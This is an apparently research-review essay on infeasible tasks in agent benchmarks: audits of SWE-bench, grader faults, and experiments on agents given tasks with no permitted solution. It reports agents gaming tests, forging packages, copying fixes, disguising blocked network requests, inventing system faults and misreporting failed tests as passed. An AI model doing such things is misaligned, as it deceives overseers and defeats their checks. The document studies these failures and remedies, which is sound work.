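Ordinary assignments often have no reference solution, because a team that already had the finished work wouldn't need the agent. An engineer can still do part of the job first. In a database migration, for example, the engineer could migrate one table from the agent's account, with the required backup and approval. This would reveal a missing permission or a six-minute wait, but not a problem specific to another table.

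The third step is to check that the grader accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty one. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed these tasks and scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. A grader like this rewards stopping, but it can't distinguish an agent that recognised an infeasible task from one that did nothing.

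Several capable agents and people should then attempt the task, because a grader that accepts the reference solution may reject other correct ones. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks that two experts could pass and would independently reach the same verdict on. Attempts by people are most informative if those people haven't seen the reference solution.

People read the records of failed attempts to find out whether the agent or the task was at fault. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader marked 96.12 as wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. Its score rose to 95% after researchers fixed several such problems and gave it a less restrictive set-up. In another benchmark, some tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so agents could follow the instructions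 and still fail.

AI agents can do much of this reading, but people need to check the results. The auditing agents that Buchanan and colleagues used caught 20 of the 28 faulty tasks on the final list of repairs (71.4% recall) and flagged 15 that were not on it (57.1% precision). These figures may overstate how well the agents did, since their reports had helped to produce the list.

### SWE-bench Verified

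The best-known audits are of SWE-bench, which gives an agent a report of a problem in an open-source project and the code from before the fix. The grader runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three developers on each (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks and named them SWE-bench Verified.

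Many faults survived this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The review found that 59.4% of the problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

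In 35.5% of the 138 audited problems, the tests required details of one particular implementation. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many working solutions failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't request. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs, and models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

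The 59.4% is a share of problems selected because a model had trouble with them, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI did not review the other 362 in this audit, so the share of the whole benchmark could be higher than 16%.

The `get_annotation` problem has a permitted plan, which is to fix the tool and give the function that name, but the agent can't know the name. The backup that had to be fresh when an approval arrived posed the same difficulty, since some starting time would have worked but no strategy was sure to find it. A feasibility check should therefore count such a task as infeasible unless the agent can learn the missing detail from the description, the code or a person it can ask. Running the reference solution won't expose the fault, because the solution's author chose the name.

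Agents sometimes pass almost impossible tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release history. Its success is poor evidence that an agent without that memory could do the task.

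### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a 731-task coding benchmark. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents then studied each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them tell whether a detail missing from the instructions could be inferred from nearby code. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

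Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed a view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. For the kinds of fault the agents had identified, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
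|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks for review | o3 did not consistently solve them | an automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Judged faulty by the engineers | about 82 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 34.1% |

Engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so they could not find faults it had missed. On the other hand, a "broken" task may still be feasible. The engineers' most common complaint, made about 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task too easy.

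Models had also passed some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate at the time was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10% of all tasks must have been both broken and passed. Models passed some of these because the tests were weak, and others probably because they looked up the answer.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark in October, fixing 391 tasks and discarding 89. The total of 480 is far above OpenAI's estimate mainly because it includes 223 tasks where the only specific change was to grading files. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per task, judging the 200 tasks that the last round of automated audits had flagged.

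If an instruction left out something the tests required, they added it to the instruction and never rewrote the test to match. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new text. One task asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. Agents reported an application as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No agent had solved this task before the instruction said to remove the ".app" ending. With that change, all five agents that the researchers compared solved it.

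This is better evidence of a fault than a reviewer's opinion, because an added sentence turned failure into success. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had defeated every agent configuration. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15. At least one frontier system solved each of the 642 tasks in the new version, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them. (The models may remember some of the fixes, which were public before their training.)

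### Graders that accept wrong solutions

A grader can also pass incorrect work. To test for this, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write incorrect fixes designed to pass the tests, then ran the tests on them. At least one incorrect fix passed for 14 of 49 tasks (29%) from SWE-bench Verified, and for 4 of the 16 tasks with usable results (25%) from R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents.

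These samples are small, so random variation alone leaves a range of roughly 18% to 42% for the first figure and 10% to 50% for the second. The 49 tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The attacks were limited to one attempt per task on R2E-Gym and three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, so a more persistent attacker might have broken more tasks.

Even when a wrong fix can pass, agents may not submit one. To look for signs that they do, Rajan compared the published results of 134 systems and found that they passed the vulnerable tasks 14 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated as similarly difficult. The reported margin of error is only about two points, but it doesn't account for chance in which tasks were sampled, because all 134 systems faced the same 49 tasks.

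*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an audit of another training collection, SWE-Gym. The audit covered 1,854 different fixes that a small model had written and that had passed the tests. About 26% were wrong by a strict standard, which counted a fix as wrong only if two AI reviewers rejected it and a test run showed that it broke something that had worked before.

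Passing the grader doesn't prove that a task is feasible. Dan and colleagues found that in the original SWE-Bench Pro set-up, an agent could get full marks without editing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". If every passing solution is wrong, the audit hasn't found a witness plan. People need to read at least one of the passing solutions, and the grader should run somewhere the agent can't have altered.

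Tightening a lenient grader can make it reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong fixes, 65 of the 105 tests also failed on the reference solution. A second language model had approved some of these after only reading them. Adding the failing tests would have made the tasks impossible to pass with a correct fix, so each new test should first be run against the reference solution.

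### What repeated failure can show

Suppose an agent has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails 64 times in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁴, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) = 0.046

So even after 64 failures and no successes, the agent's true success rate could be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Someone who ran that agent on the task another 100 times might see four or five successes. The limit falls slowly as attempts accumulate:

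| Failures with no success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

No number of failures brings the limit to zero. Proving a task infeasible takes an argument about the task, such as an infeasibility certificate or a missing permission that every solution needs. (OpenAI's 138 problems had not necessarily failed all 64 times, since o3 had only failed to solve them consistently.)

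The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If the same memory limit stops every run, the 64 failures provide almost no evidence about the agent's skill. Anthropic warns that such shared limits make results unreliable. The 4.6% also applies only to that agent with those tools, instructions and time limits. A stronger model might solve the task on its first attempt.

Repeated failure is a good reason to inspect a task. Anthropic's guide says that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the most common cause is a broken task. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small, much weaker model. For each suspicious test, AI auditors wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description and ran the test on it. In a sample of 512 tasks, of those the model had never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with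 20% of those it had sometimes solved.

The researchers also gave never-solved tasks from a larger pool 16 more attempts each, with a bigger budget. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79% had a test that rejected correct fixes. The audit didn't find that fault in the other fifth or so, which were still unsolved after 24 attempts, and many of these were presumably just hard. Of the tasks that the model now solved at least once, 34% had the fault, so an occasional success doesn't show that a task's tests are fair. One task description asked for a warning message without giving the wording, but the hidden test accepted only the developers' exact sentence. Agents passed if they happened to reproduce it.

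AI models still had to judge whether an alternative fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the tests that the models had faulted. They agreed with the models about all eight tests from tasks that were never solved, but about only 25 of the 37 from tasks that were sometimes solved, so the 20% figure may be too high. However, repairs to the task descriptions support the models' verdicts. When the researchers added missing requirements, the model attempting the tasks succeeded an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

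### Solved in testing, infeasible in deployment

A task that agents solve in testing can become infeasible if the deployed agent has less memory, less time or fewer permissions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource cap than with the recommended limits strictly enforced.

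Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they made new approaches possible. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages. This worked with generous memory, but under tight limits the machine ran out before the agent had written any code. A permitted plan still existed, because an agent could program the mathematics from scratch, and some models did. An auditor who had seen only the first approach succeed would have had a witness plan that would fail if the agent were deployed under tight limits.

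Tasks can also break when outside services change. Many of Terminal-Bench's faults came from packages and websites that had worked when people first checked the tasks. Security rules can break tasks too. The research organisation Epoch AI blocks network access during evaluations to prevent cheating, but some SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that need it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 16 of the 500 tasks as excluded because they don't run reliably on its machines, although agents had solved 11 of them at least once elsewhere.

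An audit stays valid for only a limited time. Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed 19 more tasks for version 4.0 in August 2026 and recalibrated its time and memory limits. Rechecking a single assignment takes much less effort. Shortly before the agent starts, someone can rerun the reference solution from the agent's account and confirm that the approver is available.

The hardest difference to notice arises when a solution used a route the deployed agent isn't allowed to take. In an early round of the SWE-Bench Pro repair, a frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying the published fix from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects' code. Dan and colleagues report that only 237 of those solutions held up when GitHub was blocked. The other 114 tasks might have been infeasible without the copied answer or too hard for that model, and the pass rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

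A model may take a forbidden route even when a permitted one exists. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro for the coding company Cursor. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix from the web or the project's history. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks otherwise, closing both routes would have lowered its score by about 55 percentage points. When they were closed, its score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. An auditor should therefore list every website, file and permission that a successful run used, then repeat the run without any that the deployed agent won't have.

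Closing one route can also lead agents to look for another. When Dan and colleagues cut off the network, some agents that could not download a software package forged one, and Gemini disguised a request to an outside server as permitted traffic. The network controls blocked the request, and the forged packages failed when the researchers graded the work on a clean machine. These tasks were feasible, since at least one frontier system had solved every task in the set with the network closed.

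## Experiments on agents given tasks with no permitted solution

Auditors try to remove infeasible tasks from benchmarks, but several research groups have built such tasks on purpose because they make shortcuts easy to detect. When an agent passes a solvable coding task, somebody has to read its work to find out whether it solved the problem or only satisfied the grader. If the task has no permitted solution, any agent that passes must have taken a shortcut.

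A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because the agent may have stopped and reported the problem, kept trying until its time ran out, or attempted a shortcut that didn't work. The pass rate is therefore a minimum for how often agents try to cheat, and it doesn't show how often they stop safely.

### How ImpossibleBench works

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, so that the tests contradict the written task descriptions. LiveCodeBench is a set of short, self-contained programming problems.

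Suppose a description asks for a function that doubles a number, and a test checks that it turns 2 into 4. The one-off version changes the expected answer to 5, so a program can pass only by departing from the description. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second that expects 5, so no function that always gives the same answer for 2 can pass both.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. To check that each SWE-bench task was impossible, the researchers ran the new tests on the original reference solution and on an empty one, and dropped the alteration if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. After further checks, 349 tasks remained in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks had no reference solutions, so the researchers could not check them this way.

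A conflicting pair of tests is almost an infeasibility certificate by itself, since 4 and 5 can't both be the correct output. Whether the one-off version is infeasible depends more on the wording of the task description, because a test that the reference solution fails might still fit another reasonable reading of it.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop if they found a faulty one. They could submit up to ten times, and after each failed attempt they saw which tests had failed.

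All eight models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting versions, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, o3 passed 49%, and the eight models averaged 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was rarer on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed three of the 103 one-off versions.

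Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard tasks. The researchers suggest that a model needs to understand some of the code even to take a shortcut, and that this takes longer on a hard task.

The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, some of which left the tests untouched. A few passes may have been honest mistakes. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and said this kept the program compatible with older settings. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

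### Stricter instructions, restricted tests and a way out

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. With the loosest instructions, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the conflicting versions. Adding an instruction to stop at a faulty test and explain what was wrong with it cut that rate to 1%, and cut o3's from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

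Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't stop agents from cheating in ways that left the tests unchanged.

In the main experiment, agents were told to stop but had no proper way to do so. The program running them required a fixed number of turns and returned more feedback after each failed submission. The researchers then let agents abort by submitting a set phrase that asked for a person, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the original, solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

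So for GPT-5, a working exit did far more than firmer wording, as the earlier model of evasion would suggest.

### Newer models on seven of the tasks

The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face prompted Zhang's study *The Troy Moment* (2026). Zhang gave seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each task also contained a real bug that the agent could fix.

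When only the contradiction was present, no model edited the protected tests in any of 46 valid runs. No model edited them in 104 further runs with a message that another agent had done so. In a separate condition, agents received a false message that they had permission to edit the tests, and a few then edited them.

The samples are small, with 20 runs by Fable, 16 by Sol and 10 by Gemini, for a total of 46. By the formula used earlier for repeated failures, zero edits in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and zero in 46 with a rate of about 6%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs reuse the same seven tasks.

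Even so, Sol's zero in 16 is far below GPT-5's 54%. Zhang's set-up probably explains some of the gap. Every agent received a message at the start saying that the tests contradicted each other and that no change to the program could satisfy them, so agents didn't have to discover this through repeated failures. They could also escalate, refuse or stop on any turn. Zhang's main measure counted only edits to the tests, whereas ImpossibleBench counted every pass, including those GPT-5 achieved without changing the tests.

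The wording of the instructions changed how the runs ended. Under Zhang's strict instructions, Fable escalated to a human in all 13 runs, Gemini in 4 of 8 and Sol in 2 of 12. Under wording adapted from ImpossibleBench, no model escalated in any of 13 runs, although the option was still available. That wording told agents to stop at a faulty test but didn't ask them to report it. An agent that stops without explaining why has respected the constraints, but the person who set the task doesn't know what went wrong.

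Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model from 2026, did worse. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report that it cheated in 97% of runs on one conflicting task and 41% on another, despite instructions not to.

### When a required package cannot be obtained

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on tasks blocked by missing software rather than contradictory tests. The agents had to set up projects so that their tests would run, but each project needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a company server that only the company's own network could reach. If the tests passed, the agent had either written a fake package or changed the tests.

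SetupX, an existing system for this kind of work, faked the package in all 16 runs when no rule forbade it. This broke no constraint, and programmers often write stand-ins for missing parts. But when the prompt prohibited replacements and told the agent to report that the project could not be set up, SetupX still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs.

In one run, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that it should report failure, but then decided that it was only "providing the missing dependency" and wrote the fake. When the rule was in the project's documentation instead of the prompt, many agents never opened the file, and 21 of 24 runs ended with a fake.

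Matter then built a simpler agent to test possible remedies one at a time. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a fake package or altered tests.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
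| The policy with a rule against replacements | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction not to replace packages, but to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| That instruction and a report that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a policy. A rule that named the forbidden behaviour helped Luna considerably even without a way to report, but Qwen needed both.

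With the direct instruction alone, Qwen produced fakes in only three of 16 runs, but it continued the other 13 until they reached the limit of 60 steps, which still counts as a false continue. When reporting failure also ended the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 runs and reached the limit in one.

Matter included a solvable project as a control. With each of these remedies, the agents set it up correctly every time and never reported it as blocked.

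The best remedy did not automatically work in existing systems. Repo2Run, another set-up system, reminds its agent after every step to make the tests pass. With the remedy added to its prompt, all 16 runs still ended with the tests passing. After Matter gave the agent a proper reporting tool, 13 still did. The number fell to zero only after Matter also removed the reminder and replaced the prompt with one that emphasized passing less. A prohibition and an exit may achieve little if the rest of the prompt pushes the agent to pass the tests.

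### Reporting a faulty grader

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested similar remedies on programming problems that have correct solutions but faulty checkers. Some checkers reject valid answers and others rely on incorrect test data, so an agent can solve a problem and still be unable to pass.

Eight recent models cheated in 23.6% of runs without any remedy. A brief warning in the prompt reduced this to 16.9%, a reporting tool to 15.0%, a written policy to 9.7%, and the tool and policy together to 5.3%. With both the tool and the policy, only two models, both Gemini, still cheated, and one of them had cheated slightly more with either remedy alone.

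The 23.6% is not typical of current models, because Gomez screened 14 models and excluded the six that cheated in less than 8% of runs. The reductions are still useful evidence, and they didn't come from agents giving up. By independent checks, agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither remedy and 52.5% with both.

The reporting tool helped on its own here but had no effect in Matter's study, which borrowed it. This may be partly because Matter kept the tool's original list of problem types, which had no entry for a missing package, although the tasks and most of the models also differed.

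### Rules that cannot all be obeyed

An agent's own rules can also conflict. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) began the study in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* after a banking agent built on GPT-4o produced fake error messages when a user threatened to end the session. The agent resumed its work when the user moved on.

In the experiments, the agent had to help customers with requests such as billing questions, but its rules blocked access to the information it needed. The researchers then eliminated its ways of avoiding this conflict one by one, for example by removing the data it might have leaked and barring it from dropping its assigned character.

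At the first four levels of pressure, the agent invented no system faults in 360 turns, but it broke other rules, leaking data 62 times and dropping its character 26 times. The researchers then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each with more ways out closed off. The agent invented faults in six of these sessions. In one case it blamed a slow hand-off to a billing module, though its instructions mentioned no such module. It invented faults in 14 turns across the four sessions with some ways out closed off, and in 71 turns across the four where the researchers had tried to close them all.

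The instructions also gave the agent some encouragement. As the levels rose, they permitted plausible explanations, then hinted at excuses of this kind, and finally included examples. But the agent invented no fault in two sessions, so even these instructions didn't force it to lie.

Once the agent had started inventing faults, it seldom used correct data when given it. The researchers inserted the correct billing data into six conversations at different points. The agent used the data in the one conversation where it had not yet invented anything. Of the other five, it ignored the data in four and combined it with more claims about system problems in one. Each conversation was a single trial with one fairly old model, so the pattern needs replication.

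In one variant, an agent playing a compliance officer invented nothing at the lower of the two levels, because it could stay in character and tell a customer that it was not authorised to comment.

### Deadlines, scarce resources and a tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how pressure affected twelve models. In each of 979 simulated scenarios, an agent had a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The agent was told in its instructions that either tool would complete the task, but that using the forbidden one would have serious consequences. The pressure came in messages about, for example, an approaching deadline, dwindling computing resources or financial losses.

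Even before the first of these messages, the agent had no permitted way to complete the task. The permitted tool returned an error every time, and the agent learned that its own request was not the cause. The researchers had used a computer check to confirm only that agents could gather all the information they needed to use the tool, so the check passed scenarios that nobody could complete safely.

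Without pressure, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end of a series of twelve increasingly urgent messages, the average had risen to 46.9%. When the researchers asked whether the tool was allowed, the models almost always said it wasn't. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%, although the warnings stayed the same.

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% can't be attributed to pressure alone, because the first figure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the second covers that round and twelve more. Over the extra rounds, the agent had many more chances to use the forbidden tool and could see many more errors from the permitted one. An agent that gave up on the task still received the next message and had to decide again.

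The last column of the table shows roughly the highest cumulative misuse rate each model could have reached through repetition alone, if the chance of misuse in each scenario had stayed the same for all 13 rounds. For a first-round rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)¹³.

| Model | Misuse without pressure | Misuse by the end | Most that repetition alone would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
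| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Repetition could explain the whole increase in the first three models, but not in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which became more likely to misuse the tool as the run went on. That rise may have come from the pressure or from the growing number of errors. More than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a message, which is some separate evidence that the messages mattered. Sending another group of agents twelve neutral reminders would give a better comparison.

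### What builds up before an agent cheats

Two studies examined the internal activity of models working on impossible tasks. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes activity patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. The researchers found them by recording the model's activity as it processed stories about characters with each emotion. The patterns influence behaviour, but they don't show that the model feels anything.

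In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct general method could. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut, and subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, the model cheated more when the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern and less when they strengthened the "calm" pattern. Sometimes the model cheated more while its written reasoning still looked composed, so a reader might have seen no warning. The "desperate" pattern also appeared in a long coding session when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget.

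Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for a broader pattern, called task badness, which they extracted from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model cheated, then fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks. It stayed high when the model failed honestly. No fixed level separated runs with cheating from runs without it, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs.

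Moderately weakening the pattern reduced cheating from 97% to 39% on one task. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but when it didn't cheat, it used up its submissions on honest fixes that could not pass. Weakening the pattern further eliminated cheating, but the model then often reported that failed tests had passed, so it would be no use for reporting a blocked task.

The link also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, another open model, the pattern was about as strong in runs where the model failed honestly as in runs where it cheated.

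### Ordinary blocked work

The audits of SWE-bench Verified found that real tasks contain faulty tests. But in ImpossibleBench the agent can read the tests, and two of them may directly contradict each other. In real work, an agent is more likely to be unsure whether a block is permanent. An approver who hasn't answered may reply in ten minutes, and someone else may have the missing password.

Ordinary work also has a wider range of acceptable outcomes than these experiments. An agent that can migrate only 11 of 12 database tables can deliver those 11 and explain what happened to the last one. Most of the experiments recorded only a pass or a violation, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would choose a partial result.

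Agents may also notice that a task is contrived. Matter rebuilt two of the projects after an agent remarked that one appeared to be only a test. Agents that suspect a test may behave better than they would in deployment, or may take the rules less seriously because nothing real is at stake.

The missing packages in Matter's experiment and the faulty checkers in Gomez's are the closest to everyday obstacles. The faults Gomez used were already in the benchmark. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that ordinary company rules combined with a server failure can produce conflicts like those in their experiment. That is plausible for the milder versions, but few companies would give a customer-service agent examples of false excuses.

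### Which studies isolate the effect of infeasibility

Agents sometimes cheat on solvable tasks too. To measure how much infeasibility increases cheating, researchers need to compare two versions of a task that differ only in whether a permitted solution exists.

| Study | Solvable comparison |
|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The same tasks with their original tests |
| Matter | A different project |
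| Gomez | Nine different problems with sound checkers |
| Zhang | None |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | None, since the rules blocked the request at every level |
| Sehwag and colleagues | None, since the permitted tool always failed |

ImpossibleBench comes closest to isolating the effect of infeasibility, but it mainly compares cheating on the impossible versions with ordinary scores on the originals, which can include dishonest passes. The researchers used AI monitors to search the passing runs on the originals for cheating, then read some of the flagged runs and found that most were real cases. Some cheating therefore occurred on solvable tasks too, so infeasibility can't account for all of GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on the impossible versions.

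Gomez found almost no cheating on the problems with sound checkers, which suggests that the faulty checkers caused most of it. But the two sets contained different problems and may have differed in other ways. In Matter's study, SetupX correctly restored a missing component in three real projects where a public copy existed. In a fourth, the tests needed a secret key that the agent couldn't obtain, so it invented one and changed a test to match. Four projects are too few to support a general conclusion.

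Even a perfectly matched pair would leave the cause uncertain, because an agent doesn't observe infeasibility directly. It sees its attempts fail, which also happens on hard tasks that have a solution. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a difficult but solvable programming problem and a function that returned the answer, which it was not supposed to use. After 23 failures, the model wrote that it couldn't produce a solution and might cheat.

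A small change to PropensityBench could separate these influences. The permitted tool could work on the first attempt in some runs, on the fifth in others and never in the rest. Agents in the second and third groups would have the same experience for the first four attempts. If both groups turned to the forbidden tool at the same rate during those attempts, the cause would be the failures and what the agents concluded from them, since the second group could still have succeeded with the permitted tool.

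## What agents believe about whether a task can be done

An agent can't directly observe whether a task can be done. It has to judge from its instructions, its tools and the results of its own attempts, and it can be wrong in either direction. In the database migration, the agent can finish on time if each approval takes 5 minutes but not if each takes 6. If it expects 5-minute approvals when they take 6, it will carry on with a job it can't finish, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will give up on a job it could have finished.

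| | Agent believes it can finish | Agent believes it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Task is feasible | Ordinary work | False stop |
| Task is infeasible | False continue | Safe stop |

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same grid to define what an agent should do. The right-hand column is an optimistic description of what agents actually do, because it shows an agent stopping when it believes it is blocked. In the earlier model of evasion, such an agent stops only if stopping is worth at least as much to it as breaking a rule.

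A feasible task can therefore still lead to a violation. In the same model, an agent that underestimates its permitted route's chance of success may evade the constraints even though the route would probably have worked, and a couple of timeouts could be enough to cause that underestimate. A witness plan helps here only if the people who found it give it to the agent.

An agent that correctly believes it is blocked may not report that. It may have no way to do so, as in the main ImpossibleBench experiment, or its training may have rewarded answers that look complete.

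### Agents with a missing tool

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (May 2026), Cheng, Cai and colleagues tested whether agents notice when they lack a tool they need. Their program, FeasiGen, turns solvable tasks into infeasible ones. They started with 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks in which the agent has a fixed list of tools, such as functions for looking up a customer or making a payment. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks. For each task, FeasiGen then removed every tool that all the successful runs had used. If every run used the payment function, but one also used a search engine and the others a wiki, it removed only the payment function. This produced 1,036 tasks.

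A tool that appears in every observed solution may still be replaceable, because there may be another solution that none of the three models tried. Two people therefore checked whether a sample of 283 tasks could be finished with the remaining tools. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the missing tool's job. For example, FeasiGen removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The reviewers had no clear reason for the remaining five.

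The researchers then gave the infeasible tasks to nine models. They told each model to judge first whether its tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. They also prohibited workarounds and answers from memory. Averaged over the four benchmarks, false-continue rates ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. If about 5% of the tasks were feasible, up to 5 percentage points of each rate could come from agents that were right to continue, which would be a larger share of GPT-5.5's rate than of Qwen's.

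These rates are high for a problem that an agent could spot by reading a list. GPT-5.5 proved hundreds of formal specifications unrealizable when its only task was to decide whether they were realizable. Models seem less able to notice that something is impossible when they are also trying to complete a task.

Across the nine models, wrongly continuing also used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. GPT-5.5, for example, used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped early and 6,000 when it didn't. No run lasted more than ten turns, so an agent that works for hours could waste far more.

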